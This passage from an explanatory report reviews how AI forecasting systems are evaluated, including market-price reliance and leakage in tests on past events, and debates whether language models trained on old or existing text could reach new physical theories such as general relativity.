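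The company also noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. Forecasting this way may be sensible, since the price often reflects more information than the model has, but the model's score then barely measures how well it reads evidence. Nobody has published a similar analysis of how Cassi's system uses prices.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. In one explanation, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The company says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut and the market put the probability in the low 90s. They were right, but raising a forecast from 92 to 100 percent improves the Brier score for that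 meeting by less than 0.01.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) reported that the company's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). The scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but the forecasters would have led either way. This is weak evidence because races in a single election are not independent, but it fits the ForecastBench finding that skilled people can improve on a market price.

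### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test a system on past ones. They take a model whose training ended before the event, set its search tool to return only pages published before then, and ask for a forecast. If information about the outcome still reaches the model, the test doesn't show how well the system forecasts.

Alur and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether Alphabet's stock would reach $190 by December 2024. The model is supposed to know nothing after July 2024, but when it searches for "Google stock price analysis", the search tool returns an article with an early publication date that somebody has since updated with the later price. Telling a model to ignore what it already knows doesn't work either. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models asked to pretend ignorance differed by 52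 percent from those of models that really didn't know.

Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65 percent of their search results leaked later information, and Murphy found 1.5 percent after using four layers of protection. Even these low rates can affect many forecasts, because one forecast may draw on dozens of results. If each forecast uses 40 results and leaks occur independently at 1.65 percent, nearly half of all forecasts will draw on at least one leaked result.

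To estimate how much leaks had helped the system, Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag them, then rescored every question with five or more flags as if the system had answered 50 percent. The Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, which suggests the leaks did little to improve the result. However, when people checked 502 search records, they found 25 leaks, 9 of which the model had missed.

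Choosing questions that have already resolved can distort a test even when no information about the outcomes leaks. Suppose a market on whether a law will pass by December resolves in May. The law almost certainly passed, because a "no" would usually have had to wait until December. A test made only from markets that resolved in May will therefore contain too many yeses, and a system that tends to predict "yes" will look better than it is.

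Claims based on past events have sometimes failed to hold up. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that a language model had slightly beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. Another researcher could not reproduce this result on a different set of questions, and critics suspected that the search tool had returned articles published after the forecast dates. In 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed that a system had matched superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions, but at the time models were still clearly behind on live questions. The 2026 evidence from ForecastBench and Metaculus is stronger because forecasters had to submit their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

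### How much comes from reading evidence

In their most informative experiment, Alur and colleagues separately varied whether the model could search and whether it saw the market price, using ForecastBench's 76 market questions. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the sites of the largest prediction markets.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.116 |
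| The model and the market price | 0.103 |
| The market price alone | 0.096 |
| The model and its own searches | 0.085 |
| The model, its searches and the market price | 0.075 |

Searching improved the model's score by 0.031, more than twice as much as seeing the market price did. With search but no price, the model beat the market. So it gained more from reading the news than from copying the market's forecast, although 76 questions are too few to establish the exact figures, and leaked information could have helped the searches.

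A small live test is consistent with this. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search but no market prices, while the market scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, which is worse than forecasting 50 percent every time.

The crowd was more accurate than the system on a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, all from actively traded markets, where the market price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. But combining the two worked better than using either alone. The best combination scored 0.106, with a weight of about one third on the system's forecast and two thirds on the price. If the system's forecast is 70 percent and the market price is 55 percent, this combination gives 60 percent. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the traders had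 missed or underrated. The interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so on such questions its forecast improved on the price but deserved less weight.

We can't fully separate forecasting from evidence and repeating other people's forecasts. News reports quote polls, analysts and betting odds, so a model may pick up others' forecasts without ever visiting a market's website. Human forecasters also use other people's forecasts, and one superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The Metaculus tournaments limit this problem by hiding the professionals' answers, though a bot could still find betting odds on the same event. Bots that match professionals under those conditions must be learning a good deal from published evidence, or at least choosing well among published opinions.

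Matching the best human forecasters might also mean coming close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. The market price had not reached that limit in 2025, since the combined forecast was more accurate and used the same published information. It is still unclear whether superforecasters have reached it. If bots pass them and keep improving on new questions, that would show that much of the human error was avoidable.

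Markets cover few of the questions that companies and governments want answered. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result will happen, so neither a market nor a leaderboard can directly score the answer.

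## Whether new theories can be reached from existing text

A forecaster answers a question that somebody else has written, often just by choosing between yes and no, whereas a scientist proposing a new theory has no list of answers to choose from and may need concepts that nobody has used before.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) roughly sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were new laws, and calculus was a new framework. Their AI examples include predictions of protein shapes as new solutions and a formula for the concentration of dark matter as a new law. They list no AI example of a new framework.

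Most AI contributions so far answer questions that people have posed in existing terms. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) describes a model that found a simple formula for a quantity in particle physics after physicists had identified the problem. But there is no sharp line between using concepts and inventing them. In 2026 a model settled Erdős's question about distances between points. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions. According to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), the model also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

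Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in February 2026. In the version quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

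How much a model would have to invent depends heavily on the year its text ends. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with all the text up to 1911 could read both papers, so it would not have to think of the equivalence, but it would still have to discover that the right mathematics is the geometry of curved spaces. A cutoff of 1906 would be a stricter test of invention because the model would have to think of both.

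### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

They tested how surprising later history was to the model, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise depends on the probability *P* that the model gives to a text:

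$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2<sup>−80</sup>, for example, its surprise is 0.8 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A description may be surprising only for its vocabulary, so low surprise is not the same as a good forecast. A model that has never seen the word "television" will give a low probability to any sentence that contains it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. On year-by-year histories, the model's surprise rose for events after 1840, but so did that of other models of old text, including one whose training text contained the history used in the test. A rise after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the cutoff caused it.

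Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They gave talkie's family of models a few Python functions as examples, asked for new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than "modern twins", which had the same design but were trained on web pages, some containing code. The talkie models' correct programs were all either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Scores improved slowly with model size.

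Later knowledge also got into the training text. Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. According to 张, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Such leaks are especially harmful to a test of discovery, because a modern footnote in one misdated edition could reveal the theory the model is supposed to find.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with their model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the scanned books. When they trained the model to answer questions, they took the answers from texts published before 1913 and allowed the answers to contain only words from the source passage and a short list of words such as "the". They still don't claim to have removed every leak.

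### The attempt on quantum theory and relativity

The most direct attempt at a test like Hassabis's uses Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Luo and colleagues list it as GPT-1900 and give its size as 3.29 billion parameters. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that Einstein used in developing general relativity.

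The model usually failed, producing plausible-sounding physics in the style of its sources without working out how the observations were related. Its most interesting answer, that light breaks up into many separate pulses, is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in discrete quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. If people pick out the one answer among many that resembles a famous theory, the resemblance may be luck. A real discovery would include a reason to prefer that answer and a prediction that follows from it.

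These models are also so weak that we can't infer much from their failures about what text contains. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on school science questions, most of which have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
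| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so there is no reason to expect it to derive relativity. Some of the gap between talkie and its modern twin comes from modern vocabulary. The gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. Scanning errors in old books probably explain some of the rest.

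Old text is also scarce. Talkie's training text comes to around 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, at about four bytes per token, which is a twentieth of what LeCun estimated a large model had been trained on by 2024. TypewriterLM was trained on only 54 billion tokens, with more than two passes over them. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. They hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, but none seems to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of this kind.

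Even a model as capable as the first ChatGPT would be much weaker than the ones that proved new theorems in 2026, so it could fail Hassabis's test because it lacked mathematical skill. Developers could reduce this problem by training it against a verifier on generated mathematics exercises, which need not reveal any later physics. A success would be much stronger evidence than a failure, provided nobody could find a leak of later physics into the training data.

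### Zahavy's argument that models cannot make the leap

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models could not invent general relativity however much computing power they had. He starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all metals expand when heated and this rod is metal, it will expand when heated. Induction infers the rule from seeing many metal rods expand when heated. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, as when somebody finds a wet kitchen floor and suspects a burst pipe.

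In Zahavy's view, induction could not have led to general relativity because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed is proportional to its weight, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Deduction would not have been enough either, because it can't supply its own axioms.

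Zahavy concedes that a language model could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and that it could try to model a theory of gravity on electromagnetism. He thinks that, given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive the final equations and might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

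According to Zahavy, a language model could not think of the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, and they all seem to fall alike, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically the same. Zahavy thinks he reached this conclusion by simulating a bodily experience that language had no ready description for. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* contrasts this with a doctor choosing among known diseases, a form of abduction that Zahavy accepts models can perform. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable and seeing what happens.

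Part of Einstein's insight was available from written physics, though. Galileo's law that all bodies fall alike implies that a falling observer will see nearby objects float, so no memory of falling is needed to work this out. But the law does not imply that free fall is equivalent to the absence of gravity for light, clocks and everything else in physics. Einstein had to guess that, and he could not have learned it from bodily experience, since nobody can feel gravity bend light.

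In Hla's experiment, the model received the elevator thought experiment and still failed, so it lacked much more than the leap.

### Replies about Planck and Feynman

In August 2026, Balani and Panda replied in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that reaching new axioms does not require a body. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 explained how hot objects radiate by assuming that they exchange energy in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. Planck avoided this result by changing the mathematical assumptions, without imagining any bodily experience.

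Planck is a good counterexample to Zahavy's claim about embodiment, but Balani and Panda go too far when they add that there was "no dataset to compress". Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of radiation, and then looked for assumptions that would let him derive it. Shalyt and colleagues class the early formula as a fit to data. So Planck had an error to reduce, and a system that learned from measurements could have got part of the way to his theory.

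Balani and Panda also summarize two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different, largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. The elevator thought experiment was therefore not the only way to reach general relativity, though quantum field theory did not exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some abduction means recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram or an equation can reveal. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it equates a body's weight with its resistance to acceleration.

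Balani and Panda's own explanation is that a system will abandon a false theory only if holding it carries a physical penalty. They argue that a language model with fixed parameters faces no such penalty, whatever its size. As evidence, they cite tests in which accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent on harder causal tasks while the uncertainty in the models' output barely changed. That is a sign of poor calibration, but a badly calibrated model can still propose a good theory. It is also unclear what physical penalty Planck faced, since his brain presumably used about as much energy when he believed classical physics as when he gave it up.

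### Physics that no textbook describes

A current model can write out general relativity from memory, so asking it to invent the theory would not show whether it can reach new ones. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses made-up laws to avoid this problem. In one world, force produces speed rather than acceleration (*F* = *mv* instead of *F* = *ma*), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The models received 12 observations of this kind in everyday language and were not allowed to use words such as "mass", "friction" or "Newton".

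Each model first had to infer a small set of rules that explained the observations. In separate sessions, it then restated its rules precisely, predicted what would happen in new situations, and checked its work for mistakes. Two language models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements if they disagreed in more than 25 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts.

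Six of the 15 attempts passed. Three more, all by GPT-5.5, had the right physics but failed because their rules were repetitive or badly organized. Gemini failed to infer acceptable rules in four of its five attempts, and Zhang reports that it had fallen back on *F* = *ma*. Yet three of those four attempts made correct predictions, which a model using *F* = *ma* should have got wrong. Using a forbidden word in the rules counted as a failure, even if the word was used only to deny that it applied, so Gemini's failures on the rules may understate what it had worked out.

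The models also passed six of 15 attempts in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, where heavy things fall faster and fire naturally rises. They failed all 15 attempts in "Decay World", where every directly measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value each second. In that world, they nearly always predicted the direction of change correctly, but often computed the wrong amount because they went back to using ordinary physics.

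That failure may be partly due to the rule, which can't apply to every quantity at once. If an orbit's radius and period both shrink by 1 percent, the orbital speed, which is also measurable, stays the same. A model has to select which quantities the rule covers, and a reasonable selection may differ from the one in the answer key.

The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In the *F* = *mv* world, six attempts contained a physics error, and in five of those the model reviewed its work and found no errors. This would be a serious handicap in real research, where nobody has a known answer to check against.

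These results show that models can sometimes infer an unfamiliar law from a description, which is some evidence that they don't only repeat known physics. But *F* = *mv* is not entirely new to them. It resembles a common misconception that physics teachers write about, and slow motion through a thick liquid follows a similar law. Zhang also chose the 12 observations to reveal the rule, whereas Einstein had to work out which of thousands of known facts mattered. Several newer versions of the models have been released since.

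Invented worlds could also be useful for training. A program can simulate any number of them and immediately check a model's predictions, so the model gets feedback on a small version of theory-building. No published result shows whether skill gained this way would carry over to real physics.

### Discoveries and facts that occur only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study discovery with a statistical method that estimates how much remains unseen from how many things have been seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 150 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 15 percent. Uzunoglu and colleagues apply the method to facts in a training text, and call the share that occur once the monofact rate, *μ*.

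Their theory assumes that each document states one fact, that the training text contains only true statements drawn at random, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. A small "frontier" of the statements absent from the text is plausible, and each of these has a chance between *α* and *β* of being true, given the training text. The theory also requires that the model not group frontier statements with statements from the training text when it assigns probabilities.

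The remaining terms describe the model. Its calibration error *c* is the extent to which its probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and *ρ* is the share of its new statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. With a very large training text, the probability *D* that a generated statement is a discovery has approximately these limits:

$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\mu-c) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta(\mu+c)$$

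Suppose 20 percent of facts occur once, frontier statements have between a 10 and a 30 percent chance of being true, half of the model's new statements fall outside the frontier, and the calibration error is negligible. The lower limit is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent, and the upper limit is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Within the frontier, the model would produce between 2.3 and 9 false statements for every true one, so somebody would have to test the statements.

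To check the theory, the researchers trained two models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, to name a material from its chemical elements, desired properties and a partial description of its structure. The test materials first appeared in a database after the training data ended. In a second task, the models proposed a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in cells. In both tasks, the models found more correct answers as the share of one-off examples in training rose. For materials, this held even when the number of different chemical systems stayed the same. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the same training data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated.

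These experiments fit the theory only loosely. The theorem is about statements that occur once, but in the materials experiment the researchers counted combinations of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occur once. The theorem also assumes that the training examples are drawn at random, but the researchers chose them to reach a certain monofact rate. Nobody knows *α* or *β* for a real science, so the formula can't predict how many discoveries a model will make.

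The formula is even less informative about new theories. It gives the naming of an unknown compound of known elements, which is a discovery within existing concepts, the same weight as general relativity. It also describes statements that a model generates directly from what it has learned, whereas a scientist, or a model with a computer, can spend months deriving consequences from one idea and discarding those that fail.

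### How long the world takes to settle a theory

An AI system that proposes theories needs a way to learn which ones are good. Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, argues that checking them can take decades or centuries, far too long for the training that worked in mathematics. Copernicus's 1543 theory that the Earth goes round the Sun predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's ancient theory, in which everything goes round the Earth. It wasn't simpler either, because Copernicus had to add more small circles to replace one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices that he disliked. A training program that rewarded accuracy on the data of 1543 would not have favored his theory over Ptolemy's.

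If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Ancient critics of a Sun-centred system objected that nobody could see this shift. Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus's book. But astronomers had other evidence by the 1720s, when James Bradley found a different yearly shift in starlight that the Earth's motion explains. Most astronomers had long accepted by then that the Earth moves.

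A failed prediction doesn't quickly refute a theory, because scientists can keep the theory and change an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where they expected. The same reasoning about Mercury led them to propose a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist, though both proposals were sensible ways to defend Newton's theory at the time.

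Patel's other example is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and better measurements fit Prout's idea less well. A century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with nearly whole-number weights. Patel concludes that a community of AI scientists would need members with different convictions who keep pursuing ideas even when the evidence seems to be against them.

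He also points to natural selection, which may suit a test on old text better than relativity. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the theory independently, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating by the 1850s. One of them was Charles Lyell's argument, published from 1830, that the Earth is very old. The training text for a model with an 1857 cutoff could include Lyell's work and many reports by pigeon breeders, fossil hunters and travellers. But Darwin and Wallace had also spent years observing animals and plants abroad, so the test would show whether written reports could have replaced those observations.

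### Earlier signs of a good theory

If the final verdict takes so long, a training program could reward signs that tend to appear sooner. Simplicity is the easiest to define. One can measure a theory *T* by the number of bits needed to state it, plus the number needed to record how the data *D* depart from its predictions:

$$\text{total length} = L(T) + L(D\mid T)$$

One rule for choosing between theories is to add the bits needed to state each theory to the bits needed to record its errors, and prefer the smaller total. A theory that takes 150 bits to state and leaves 800 bits of errors beats one that takes 100 and leaves 900 by 50 bits. The rule stops a theory from fitting the data by adding endless corrections. But it would not have favoured Copernicus's theory in 1543, which was neither shorter nor more accurate than Ptolemy's. It would have favoured Kepler's version some decades later,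 which replaced the circles on circles with a single ellipse for each planet.

Zahavy objects that a theory's simplicity often becomes visible only in hindsight. Einstein's 1913 draft had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, and a program that rewarded short theories might have selected Newton's theory plus the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. General relativity is short when written in the mathematics of curvature, but becomes very long if that mathematics must be explained first.

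Judged by how much it unified, Copernicus's theory had some merit from the start. Planets sometimes seem to reverse their course across the sky. Ptolemy had to build this into his theory, whereas it follows from Copernicus's because the Earth overtakes the outer planets and the inner ones overtake the Earth. General relativity likewise explains why all bodies fall alike, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Ian Leslie suggests that Michael Faraday's religious belief in an orderly creation and Einstein's belief in a unified universe guided them to explanations that the data alone did not suggest. But such beliefs can also mislead. Einstein spent much of his last three decades trying and failing to unite gravity and electromagnetism.

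Novel predictions provide the most objective feedback, and they can be tested without new instruments. A developer can withhold a recorded observation and reward a theory that predicts it. General relativity would have done very well on such a test. Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's drift unexplained, and in November 1915 Einstein's calculation gave that figure without any number he could adjust to fit. If a wrong theory were equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100, it would come within 1 of the right value only 2 percent of the time, so the match multiplies the odds in favour of Einstein's theory by about 50. The hypothesis that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused the same drift gained much less support from explaining it, because astronomers could choose the planet's mass and orbit to fit.

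According to 张, Mullainathan also proposes that developers judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by accurate prediction. Any such score can become unreliable once a model is trained to optimize it, which is why LM2LM needed real experiments on its highest-rated proposals.

For theories, the equivalent is to look for an observation that the highest-rated rivals predict differently. Sometimes that observation can't be made yet. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the Moon's, and Galileo saw them in 1610, which ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. But Tycho Brahe had already proposed that the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth, and his theory predicted the same phases. Astronomers needed far more precise instruments than anyone had in 1610 to tell Brahe's theory from Copernicus's by the motion of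 the stars.
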